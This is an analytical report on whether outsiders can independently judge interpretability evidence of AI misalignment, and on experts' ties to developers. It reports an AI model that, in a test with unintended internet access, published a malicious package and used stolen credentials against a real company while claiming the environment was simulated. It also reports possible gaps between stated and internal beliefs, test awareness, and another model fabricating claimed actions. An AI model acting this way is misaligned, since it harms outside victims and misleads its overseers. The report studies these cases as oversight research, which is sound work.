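# Who can judge interpretability evidence independently: the shortage of experts and their ties to AI developers

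## Interpretability evidence and why outsiders are asked to judge it

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes internally. Its mechanistic branch tries to identify the specific internal parts responsible for an answer or action. Frontier developers, which build the most capable AI models, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They now also use interpretability findings as evidence about whether a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims or acts in ways its developers did not intend.

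Experts can disagree about what an interpretability finding means. A regulator, a court or a company's board may then need a person or body to judge whether the finding supports the conclusion drawn from it. Few people have the skill to do this, and many of these people work for AI developers or otherwise depend on them.

### How researchers look inside a model

A language model consists mostly of its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed. The model processes text in tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token, layer after layer uses the weights to compute new lists of numbers called activations, which are the model's working state at that moment. Interpretability researchers usually need white-box access, meaning access to both the weights and the activations. Customers who only type questions and read answers don't have access to either.

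A probe tests the activations for one piece of information. A researcher collects two sets of texts, say transcripts of tests and transcripts of ordinary use, and finds a direction *v* in the activations that separates them. New texts then get a score. In the procedure that *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) sets out, the researchers take the activation *h* at each of the *T* tokens in a prompt, compute its dot product with *v*, and average the results:

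*s* = (1/*T*) Σ *h*ₜ · *v*

A high score means the text resembles the first set along that direction, but it doesn't show what the two have in common. If all the test transcripts were multiple-choice questions, the probe may have learned to detect the multiple-choice format. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites Devbunova's caution that prompt format can confound probe evidence and that researchers should therefore use several complementary measurements.

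Sparse autoencoders are separate networks, trained without labelled examples, that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a long dictionary. Researchers name the features by looking at the texts that trigger them. Hugo Bowne-Anderson's *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of Anthropic's methods, lists features from one Claude model with names such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". These names are interpretations, and a feature that fires on guilt in a novel may or may not fire for the same reason when the model handles a password.

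Steering changes a model's activations instead of reading them. In *AuditBench* (2026), a study of auditing tools on models with hidden behaviours, the researchers build an "honesty" vector by taking the activations on responses to prompts that ask for honesty and subtracting those on responses to prompts that ask for deception. They then add a scaled copy of the vector at every token position and see what the model writes. If its behaviour changes, the vector had a causal effect, which a probe cannot show. It is harder to establish that the effect came from honesty. *SteerCheck* (2026) reports that vectors built from randomised labels can keep much of the original direction. In 25.3% of random draws, the cosine similarity to the original vector was above 0.5 (where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The paper recommends breaking "steering worked" into separate claims and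 testing each.

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to follow a model's computation step by step. They replace parts of the model with a more readable approximation and map which features influence which others on a particular prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found an intermediate "Texas" step on the way to "Austin". They also reported that the method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

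### The case of Claude Mythos 5

In 2026 Anthropic applied some newer tools related to these to an incident that had affected real companies. It had given its model Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, a mock hacking task in which the model must retrieve a secret piece of data. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, repeatedly described the internet as a simulation.

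If the model believed this, the incident looks like an accident that better-configured test equipment would have prevented; otherwise, the model knowingly attacked strangers while writing down an excuse. On July 30 Anthropic took roughly the first view, describing this and two similar incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it changed its mind. It had relied on what Claude said, and it added that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" on that basis.

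Most of the evidence in the revised case is behavioural. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the session in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the session, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the moment when the model committed to the PyPI plan, adding stronger signs that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead anyway stayed at about 45%. It stopped uploading by the original route only when a line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

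The internal measurements used two tools. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how strongly an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word. Words of doubt such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a paragraph of plain English. In 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called its surroundings simulated, the NLA text indicated that the surroundings were real. In one example, the model wrote that it assumed the simulation had a source of cryptocurrency for players, while the NLA text described the wallet as real, funded and unauthenticated.

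Anthropic said these results were inconclusive on their own but weakly suggested that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal beliefs. Experts could disagree about even this modest claim.

### Where competent readers can disagree

Anthropic warns that NLAs can confabulate, and it offers a benign reading of some of its own results. In 103 of 2,430 answers to follow-up questions (4%), the NLA text repeatedly suggested rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, so such phrases may simply describe the text on the page. A sceptic could raise the same objection to the "this is real" signals. If an activation encodes a well-known payment company, the NLA may add "real" because the company is real, whatever Mythos 5 had concluded about the page in front of it. The usual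 reply is that two different tools agreed, and Anthropic treats such agreement as meaningful. But both tools read the same activations, so how much weight their agreement deserves depends on how independent their errors are.

The numbers are also open to dispute. Unlike the T-lens comparison, the 19% figure has no control. It appears without a matching rate for passages where the surroundings really were simulated, so a reader cannot tell how often the NLA would raise a false alarm. Anthropic ran a comparison for a second model, an internal research model that had attacked outside systems in a similar exercise. It found stable signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target and then carried on, and none in answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. Anthropic does not give the size of the second group. For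 the same question, 225 answers declined to attack and 210 of those carried on, so the second group may have been the remaining 15. If so, and if the true rate were identical in both groups, a count of zero would still occur about 48% of the time, since (200/210)¹⁵ ≈ 0.48. A count of zero would be real evidence of a difference if the comparison group had several hundred answers.

Even if the signals are sound, it is unclear whether they amount to disbelief. A model might carry some representation of doubt, as a person does when saying "I'm sure I locked the door", and still be acting on the belief it states. Anthropic itself raises another explanation. Many of its training environments are simulations, so the model may have learned to conclude that it is in one whenever it is unsure. On that account, the model is hiding nothing and has a bad habit that served it well in training. But the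 habit does not easily explain why the model continued in replays where it had just said that the target might be real. Anthropic reports that its own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and what the evidence showed. It had sounded surer about the same model in the Mythos 5 system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, where it wrote that its interpretability analyses "indicate" the model is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them.

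Since 2025 there has been a related argument about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes Anthropic's white-box investigation of it. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger over training, and when Anthropic suppressed them by steering, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. This raised the question of whether the model was better behaved or better at spotting tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, could not rule out that awareness partly explained the low deception rates (Fortune, 2025). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, thought awareness was not the main cause, because the model had also improved in situations it could not have told apart from ordinary use.

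### What a judge needs to know

The Mythos 5 dispute gives a fair idea of the knowledge a judge would need:

- How each method works and how it fails. Someone who takes an NLA paragraph for a transcript of the model's thoughts will get the case wrong, and so will someone who dismisses every such tool because it sometimes confabulates.
- Practical experience with large models on long tasks. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time if three of its own turns had followed. A judge who had never seen a model carried along by its own momentum might read the second figure as defiance.
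- Experimental statistics, especially base rates, control groups and correlated samples. Two thousand answers drawn from one transcript are not two thousand independent observations.
- Enough about the model's training to weigh rival explanations.

The last item is the hardest for an outsider to get. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, investigated a separate incident in which, by Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) draws on the model's behaviour and full chain of thought, but not on interpretability tools. In simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an out-of-scope target in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. The newer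 Anthropic models also recognised far more often that they were in an alignment test, so the researchers could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. They suspected that training had favoured finishing the task, but said they lacked the information about training needed for a high-confidence explanation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer models did better. Interpretability might help settle that disagreement, but only for someone with access to the models' activations.

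### Why the developer's own verdict may not settle the matter

Anthropic has everything on that list. It has also published a good deal that reflects badly on it, including the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident and its retreat from the July account. None of this suggests that the company is hiding the answer.

Anthropic does have a stake in the answer, though. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early versions of some training environments meant to teach the model to respect boundaries and one without them. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, within the usual variation between runs, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls removing those environments a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. A company in this position is judging its own product and decision, and its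 conclusions can affect sales, regulation and lawsuits. These interests can matter even if the company doesn't cheat. Someone had to choose which tools to run and decide that a "stable" rationalisation signal meant at least ten tokens in three of five NLA samples. Such choices have no obviously right answer, so a preference for one conclusion can influence them unnoticed.

Outsiders can reread the published transcript but cannot rerun the T-lens on it, because that requires the model's activations and Anthropic keeps the model's weights private. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit evaluator, for an independent investigation of the four incidents in Anthropic's September assessment. The investigation was initially set for eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff.

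### Independence and capture

In this report, a judge is independent if their income, career, access and standing do not depend on what they decide, and if they are free to reach and publish a conclusion that the developer dislikes. A conflict of interest is a tie that could bias a judgment, or could reasonably be thought to, whether or not it does. Capture occurs when those meant to check an industry, as a group, come to serve its interests or share its assumptions.

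A reviewer can have a tie to a developer without showing any sign of capture. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's risk verdict on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers still have to take Anthropic's power over the review into account.

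Theories of regulatory capture come from the study of other industries. George Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, treated regulation as something an industry acquires for its own benefit. Politicians and officials can provide subsidies or barriers against new competitors, and the industry can offer votes, money and jobs in return. A small group with much at stake organises more easily than a large public in which each person loses a little. Stigler tested the theory partly on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, which tended to be stricter where trucks competed more directly with the railways.

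*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes a form of capture that can occur without payment or other inducement. Writing about financial regulation before the 2008 crash, Kwak argued that regulators are more open to the views of people they identify with, people they see as having higher status, and people in their own social circles. In a technical field with no settled answers, this can bring a regulator round to the industry's outlook. A ban on payments would therefore address Stigler's mechanism but not Kwak's. A judge with no financial tie to Anthropic may still have trained alongside its researchers and learned from them which caveats to take seriously.

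Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2014), who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the volume containing Kwak's chapter, complain that scholars diagnose capture too readily. Their standard requires a defensible account of what the public interest required, evidence that decisions shifted away from it towards the industry's interest, and evidence that the industry acted with intent to cause that shift. Cultural capture fits the last requirement badly, since a shared outlook can bias a judgment without anyone intending it. A judge may also agree with a developer because the developer is right. For interpretability, even the first requirement is hard to meet, because a critic would have to establish the correct reading of the Mythos 5 evidence before showing that a judge had drifted from it.

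## How many qualified people there are and who employs them

A rough headcount can start from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which lists organisations that work on AI safety and estimates the staff at each. In September 2025 he estimated that technical AI safety had the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers, twice his estimate for 2022. He assigned each organisation to one category and placed ten under "interpretability".

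| Organisation | Type of employer | FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier developer | 40 | 33% |
| Goodfire | Other company or nonprofit | 29 | 24% |
| Transluce | Other company or nonprofit | 15 | 12% |
| David Bau's group | University | 12 | 10% |
| Timaeus | Other company or nonprofit | 8 | 7% |
| Max Tegmark's group | University | 5 | 4% |
| Tilde | Other company or nonprofit | 5 | 4% |
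| Guide Labs | Other company or nonprofit | 4 | 3% |
| Simplex | Other company or nonprofit | 2 | 2% |
| Decode Research | Other company or nonprofit | 2 | 2% |
| Total | | 122 | 100% |

The total of 122 is this report's sum of McAleese's rows. Anthropic employs a third of these people. It and Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, together employ 57%. The two university groups have a combined 17 people, or 14%, and no government body has the label.

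### How far to trust the count

For each organisation, McAleese looked at the team page, LinkedIn, and published research and the people associated with it, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess". One commenter noticed that he had listed the same organisation twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. Another thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while McAleese lists 30. He also gives 629 technical FTEs in his text but 645 in his table. None of these problems affects the ten rows above, but the figures in those rows are guesses made the same way.

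McAleese's use of a single label for each organisation matters more than these slips. He included teams that work full-time on technical AI safety or on interpretability, so Anthropic's 40 presumably include safety researchers who don't study models' internals. Many interpretability researchers are also counted under other headings. McAleese gives Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team as an example of what he counted, but he put all 30 of the company's safety staff under miscellaneous research. OpenAI's 15 are under language-model safety. AISI's 50 are all under evaluations, although some of them work on interpretability.

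The developers' share of the pool depends heavily on these choices. If all of Google DeepMind's 30 people and OpenAI's 15 worked on interpretability, the pool would be 167 and the three developers would employ 51% of it. If only half of Anthropic's 40 did, and nobody at the other two, the share would be 20%. A third is a fair guess, but the data are too limited for a much more precise estimate.

McAleese's count also misses many academics, because he looked for groups known for AI safety, and many people who study the insides of neural networks don't describe their work that way. In a 2024 comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, he said he suspected that AI safety had grown faster in universities than in the new organisations he was tracking.

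How many academics are missing depends on what counts as interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes three strands of the field. Some researchers build models that are simple enough to read from the start, such as decision trees. Others work out which parts of an input drove a particular decision. Mechanistic researchers study how a network solves a whole class of problems, and the tools in the Mythos 5 case are closest to their work. A statistician from either of the two older strands may be very good at spotting false explanations without ever having used a sparse autoencoder. Counting such people would enlarge the pool, perhaps by a lot, but they would need time to learn the tools before they could judge a case.

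One commenter tried to estimate the undercount from McAleese's revisions. In 2022 McAleese estimated that fewer than 50 technical safety researchers were working in 2016, but by 2025 he had raised his estimate for that year to more than 100. The commenter reasoned that if each update finds people whom earlier counts missed, the true number is probably 50 to 100% higher than the latest count too. For interpretability, that would raise the count from 122 to between 183 and 244.

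McAleese replied that he had added organisations, which supports the inference, but that he had also changed his method. The old estimate assumed that an organisation started with one person and grew steadily, while the new one assumes that it has had its present size in every year since its founding. The new method therefore puts Google DeepMind's safety staff at 30 in 2010. Part of the upward revision comes from this change and is not evidence that he is missing anyone today.

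The figures are also more than a year old. McAleese estimated that the number of technical AI safety staff grew 21% a year. If interpretability grew at the same rate, the 122 people in September 2025 would have become about 155 by December 2026, without correcting for any undercount.

### Checking the count against authors and attendance

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with 29 authors, provides a second measure. Six authors listed Apollo Research as their affiliation, three Anthropic and two Google DeepMind. Nine were at universities, and the other nine were at smaller organisations such as Timaeus, Goodfire and METR. Developers therefore account for only 17% of the authors, and universities for 31%. But the list includes only people who joined a project led by two Apollo researchers, so a company with dozens of specialists counts for little if few of them took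 part.

The overlap between the two lists is more informative than the shares. About ten of the 29 belonged to one of the ten organisations in the table. If the 29 were typical of the field, the table would cover only about a third of it, and the whole field would come to roughly

122 ÷ (10/29) ≈ 354 people.

Leaving out the six from Apollo, whom McAleese classified under evaluations, gives 122 ÷ (10/23) ≈ 281. Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked animals in the next. The method assumes that the second list is a random sample, which it was not. Well-known researchers are more likely than students to appear on both lists, which would make the estimate too low, but Anthropic's 40 probably include people who don't research interpretability, which would make it too high. With only 29 names, chance alone could put the estimate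 anywhere from about 230 to 600.

Workshop attendance provides a rougher check. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) that the field's workshop at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference, drew over 600 people. Many of them were probably students or researchers from other areas, and some specialists probably didn't attend. All three measures are consistent with a few hundred people doing this work regularly at the end of 2025, and they would have to be far off for the true number to be several thousand.

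### How people enter the field

A doctorate takes roughly four to six years, and a university or research grant usually pays for it. Several shorter programmes now exist that don't require a doctorate.

The best known is MATS, a charity that runs research fellowships in Berkeley and London. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* (2026), 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021, up from 446 when it advertised its summer cohort in *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. Both figures include fellows in every subject MATS supports, from interpretability to governance and, more recently, biosecurity. Fellows work with a mentor for 12 weeks and can then apply for another 6 to 12 months of funded research. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $19,200, free housing and $24,000 of computing, twice the previous summer's computing budget.

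Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, also mentors at MATS. His part of the programme gives a better idea of the numbers for interpretability alone. According to *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29* (2025), applicants spend about 12 hours on a research problem of their choice and write up what they learned. About 32 of them go on to a five-week paid online phase, which ends with a two-week research sprint in pairs. The best eight or so then spend 12 weeks in Berkeley writing a paper, and Nanda gives each pair an hour and a half a week. The Berkeley phase ends about six months after the online phase starts, and many participants stay on for an extension.

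Nanda mentored 50 junior researchers in three years. Seven of them now do interpretability research at frontier developers, and two lead research teams at AISI. He doesn't say where the other 41 work, so the share at developers can't be compared with the share at universities or nonprofits.

The placement figures for MATS as a whole are vaguer still. MATS reports that 75% of alumni work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security", and it names employers that include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, AISI, METR and David Bau's laboratory, but it does not say how many went to each. The 75% combines jobs at developers with jobs at evaluators and universities. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, about another 10% of alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups.

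A few alumni build models instead. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), three who had completed the full programme said they were working on AI capabilities, and two of them said they worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. MATS acknowledges in its advertisement for an *Impact Analyst* (2026) that its understanding of its own impact is "still more qualitative than it should be", although it directs tens of millions of dollars a year towards research.

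Anthropic itself pays for the Anthropic Fellows Program, which it planned as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. By autumn 2026, it counted more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and the fellowship now lasts four months. Each fellow gets a mentor from the company and about $15,000 a month for computing. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (2026) puts the stipend at a little more than $65,000 for the four months. At those rates, 200 fellowships would cost about $25 million, not counting the mentors' time.

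Over 65% of the fellows have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts joined Anthropic full-time. Even if only half of the 200 fellows were in past cohorts, at least 35 joined. McAleese's table lists a total of 40 Anthropic staff. The recruits work on topics ranging from jailbreaks to model welfare, so they can't all be added to the interpretability count. But the number of recruits suggests that the figure of 40 is out of date and that Anthropic hires a large share of the people it trains.

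The programme can still enlarge the pool of qualified people outside Anthropic, even though the company keeps a third of its graduates. Anthropic says it has helped many more fellows move into safety work at other organisations. It selects fellows for their research ability and does not require a PhD or earlier papers, so some of those who went elsewhere would probably never have entered the field without the programme.

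The short programmes also mean that many researchers outside the developers were trained by people who now work inside them. Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, was the MATS mentor of both Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, and Jesse Hoogland, who runs Timaeus. Nanda was the MATS mentor of Joseph Bloom, who heads AISI's model transparency work. MATS alumni co-founded Apollo, Timaeus, Simplex and Leap Labs, and a scholar from the Summer 2024 cohort co-founded Decode Research. Three of the ten organisations in the table, and the employers of nine of the review's 29 authors, therefore have founders who came through MATS.

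Training researchers this way creates the conditions for what Kwak calls cultural capture. But the same mentors teach people to look for flaws in their own results. Nanda lists scepticism among the qualities he selects for, and former fellows told him that he was good at finding flaws in their work.

### Who remains as the standard rises

A few hundred people are qualified if the term is loosely defined to include anyone who has published interpretability research or does it for a living. Publication is a fairly low bar. The typical fellow in Nanda's stream publishes a paper at a leading machine-learning conference as joint first author. In one 2025 cohort, five of his eight fellows arrived with minimal experience in the field.

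The skills a judge would need most take longer to learn. Nanda separates the daily work of coding and running experiments from what he calls research taste, which includes thinking of alternative explanations for a result and knowing when the evidence is strong enough. He says these skills take a long time to gain because the feedback is poor, and that a mentor's main job is to use them on the student's behalf. A paper from a 12-week project is therefore partly evidence of the supervisor's judgment.

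Even fewer people qualify if a judge must have worked on large models. Beginners usually practise on small ones, which are cheap to run and easier to analyse. It is hard to say how many people have worked on larger ones, because McAleese didn't record which models people study. Most of the 84 people at Anthropic, Goodfire and Transluce probably qualify, along with the interpretability staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and AISI whom he listed under other labels. Academics can also gain experience with large models without a large computing budget. A software library called nnsight lets researchers run experiments remotely on hosted open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), including one with 405 billion parameters. But this doesn't give them experience with the long tasks on which Mythos 5 went wrong.

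Experience with a frontier developer's own model is rarer, and the Fellows Program does not generally provide it. According to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* page, fellows "primarily use external infrastructure", such as open-source models and public interfaces. Public interfaces don't give white-box access, so a fellow doing interpretability will usually study a model that Anthropic didn't build. A fellow can therefore work with Anthropic's researchers for four months and publish a good paper without studying Claude's internals.

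The remaining experts are the developers' own employees. McAleese's figures for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI add up to 85 safety staff, only some of whom work on interpretability. That total is probably an undercount, and the companies have been hiring since. But each of these people has worked on their own employer's models, so only some of them would have direct experience of the model in a given dispute. If the dispute were about Mythos 5, the people who had worked directly with its activations would be some of Anthropic's current and former safety staff.

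It is debatable whether a judge needs that last kind of experience, since much of the skill carries over from one model to another. Anthropic's fellows released an open-source version of circuit tracing, and Anthropic says that outside researchers have used it to trace circuits in the models it supports and to test hypotheses by changing features and watching the output. Someone who has done this for a year will know how an attractive explanation can turn out to be wrong and which controls to ask for. Any careful reader with a grounding in statistics can see that the 19% figure in the Mythos 5 case lacks a control.

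Other questions do depend on the particular model and its training, and AISI had too little information about these. A tool's reliability can also vary between models. An outsider can measure a natural language autoencoder's false alarm rate on an open-weight model, but measuring it on Mythos 5 requires access to Mythos 5's activations.

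## Donations and grants that support researchers outside the developers

McAleese's table lists 82 interpretability staff who do not work for Anthropic. Goodfire employs 29 of them and gets its money from investors, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Another 35 work at Transluce, at Timaeus and in David Bau's group at Northeastern University. All three have accepted donations from AI developers, from those developers' staff, founders or investors, or from foundations that any of these people fund.

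### Coefficient Giving and its main donors

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Since 2014, it has directed more than $8 billion to causes ranging from global health to AI safety, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Its technical AI safety team made over $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*.

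Some of this money goes to interpretability. The table below draws on grant notices from Open Philanthropy, *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* from Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation), and a copy of the funder's records in Longterm Wiki's *Grant*.

| Recipient | Amount | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Bau, Northeastern | $562,128 over two years | November 2022 | Open Philanthropy |
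| Postdoctoral post in Bau's lab | $72,062 | September 2023 | Good Ventures |
| David Bau, Northeastern | $1,095,017 over two years | 2024 | Open Philanthropy |
| Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, Harvard | $1,000,000 over two years | No date given | Open Philanthropy |
| Christopher Potts, Stanford | $743,500 | April 2025 | Longterm Wiki |
| Timaeus, operating expenses | $1,557,000 | Probably early 2025 | Open Philanthropy |

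These six grants add up to about $5 million. The true total is higher, since Bau also received a grant in April 2022.

Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and sat in on its board meetings as a non-voting observer. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling it. Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit. These details come from a New York Times article excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026). The funder's main donors therefore still owned part of Anthropic when Bau's laboratory received the three grants in the table.

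Because of the transfer, the couple will not profit personally from the stock. But the nonprofit's assets will rise and fall with Anthropic's share price while it holds the stock, and outsiders cannot check whether it has sold any, who controls it or whom it funds. If it funds AI safety research, its budget for that research depends partly on Anthropic's success.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to list their family, close friends, former employers, mentors and financial interests. The legal team can then bring in an independent reviewer or take the staff member off the grant. The policy's public summary covers team members but doesn't mention the donors' holdings.

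There is also a family tie. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders. He led the February 2026 rewrite of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of new models. The new version recommends outside review of developers' safety claims by bodies with no financial interest in Anthropic. Yet Karnofsky himself observed that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Coefficient is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this in the article.)

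### Founders, employees and company foundations

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. In March 2026 Transformer estimated that the pledge was worth $37.8 billion. Anthropic's shares began trading in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and Pollard put the pledge at $112 billion. If the founders spent 1% of that on technical AI safety, they would be spending more than seven times what Coefficient's team granted in 2025.

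Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees may also give. The company matches their gifts of equity with its own shares, so some of what look like private donations come from Anthropic itself. Most of this money has yet to arrive, because many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

Anthropic is also setting up a fund. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company committed 5% of its shares to the fund, subject to stockholders' approval. Those shares would be worth $75 billion at the November valuation. The fund may make large donations to nonprofits, but Anthropic wholly owns it, so any grant would come from the developer.

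OpenAI's counterpart is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received about a quarter of the company's shares and pledged $25 billion to health and what it called AI resilience. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* names Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation as the two main channels through which people expect AI wealth to reach charities.

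Developers have also pooled money for outside researchers. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, some of it from philanthropists. Pooling makes grantees less dependent on any one company, but it does less to protect their independence when their findings would embarrass the whole industry.

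The technology news site TNW argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on AI companies' valuations. This dependence matters even if nobody applies pressure. If the companies' shares fell by half, the foundations and employees who hold them would have about half as much to give, and the organisations that scrutinise AI would lose funding along with other recipients.

### Transluce's disclosure

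Transluce, which builds interpretability tools and evaluates models, publishes more about its developer-linked income than most. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of this money came as unrestricted donations, which the recipient can spend as it chooses. Transluce received nothing directly from the companies, and as of November 2026 it had done no paid evaluations.

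Transluce set a fundraising target of $11 million for the year in an appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund. If its 2025 revenue was about that size, the percentages above work out to roughly $3.5 million from Anthropic's employees and about $660,000 from OpenAI's. McAleese counted 15 staff at Transluce, so without the Anthropic employees' donations it could lose funding equivalent to about five positions.

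Transluce doesn't say whether the 32% of its budget given by employees came from many donors or only a few, which would help show how much influence each donor could have. If thirty employees each gave about 1% of the budget, each would have little influence, and they would be unlikely to withdraw together unless something had angered much of the company. But a single employee who gave the whole 32% could put about a third of the budget at risk by losing interest.

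The other 62% may also include money linked to developers. Transluce counts a donor as a developer employee only if the person worked for the developer when making the gift. The 32% would therefore exclude an April donation from someone who left Anthropic in March with a large shareholding, as well as donations from outside investors. Transluce does treat the OpenAI Foundation as a developer, so any money from the foundation would not be in the 62%.

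Donations from one developer's employees can also raise doubts about a review of a competitor's model. Transluce tested OpenAI's o3 before its release in 2025 and found that the model persistently made up actions it claimed to have taken for users. That year, Anthropic employees gave Transluce more than five times as much as OpenAI employees did. There is no sign that the gifts affected the finding, and they may have come later, but someone at OpenAI who disliked the result could cite the difference. Transluce's policy addresses this concern by requiring it to disclose, when it publishes an evaluation, funding from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors and those competitors' employees.

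### What METR refuses

METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk verdict, has a stricter funding policy. It has accepted no funding from AI companies, and according to its *Why donate?*, it cannot take donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier developers. Including donations made at an employee's direction matters because wealthy employees often give through charitable accounts that someone else administers.

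METR's written rule now excludes donations from all employees of AI developers, but it was once more permissive. In an earlier fundraising post, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, said it was open to gifts from individual employees as long as they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. In March 2026 Transformer reported that the rule excluded executives and people METR worked with directly on major risk decisions, though METR was already stricter in practice.

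Refusing this money makes it harder for METR to hire. METR competes with the developers for researchers, and the same fundraising post described recruitment as partly constrained by fundraising. Still, AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research* puts the commitments METR raised in the six months to August 2026 at about $71 million. A smaller, less well-known group might not be able to raise enough without this money.

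The refusal also leaves several ties in place:

- METR uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from the developers, meaning free use of their models for evaluations, research and engineering.
- METR's public wording covers employees and companies, and doesn't mention former employees or investors. Among the donors METR thanks are Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it named Tallinn as lead investor and Schmidt and Moskovitz among the others.
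- METR receives money from pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. An Anthropic employee could give to such a fund without naming METR, and METR's donation page does not explain how it treats that case.
- Anthropic's right to veto METR's review came from the agreement that gave METR access. A rule about donations cannot remove it.

METR has therefore cut its most direct financial ties to AI developers. It still depends partly on people who became rich from technology companies, as would almost any organization raising tens of millions of dollars for AI safety.

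### How a grant could change a judgment

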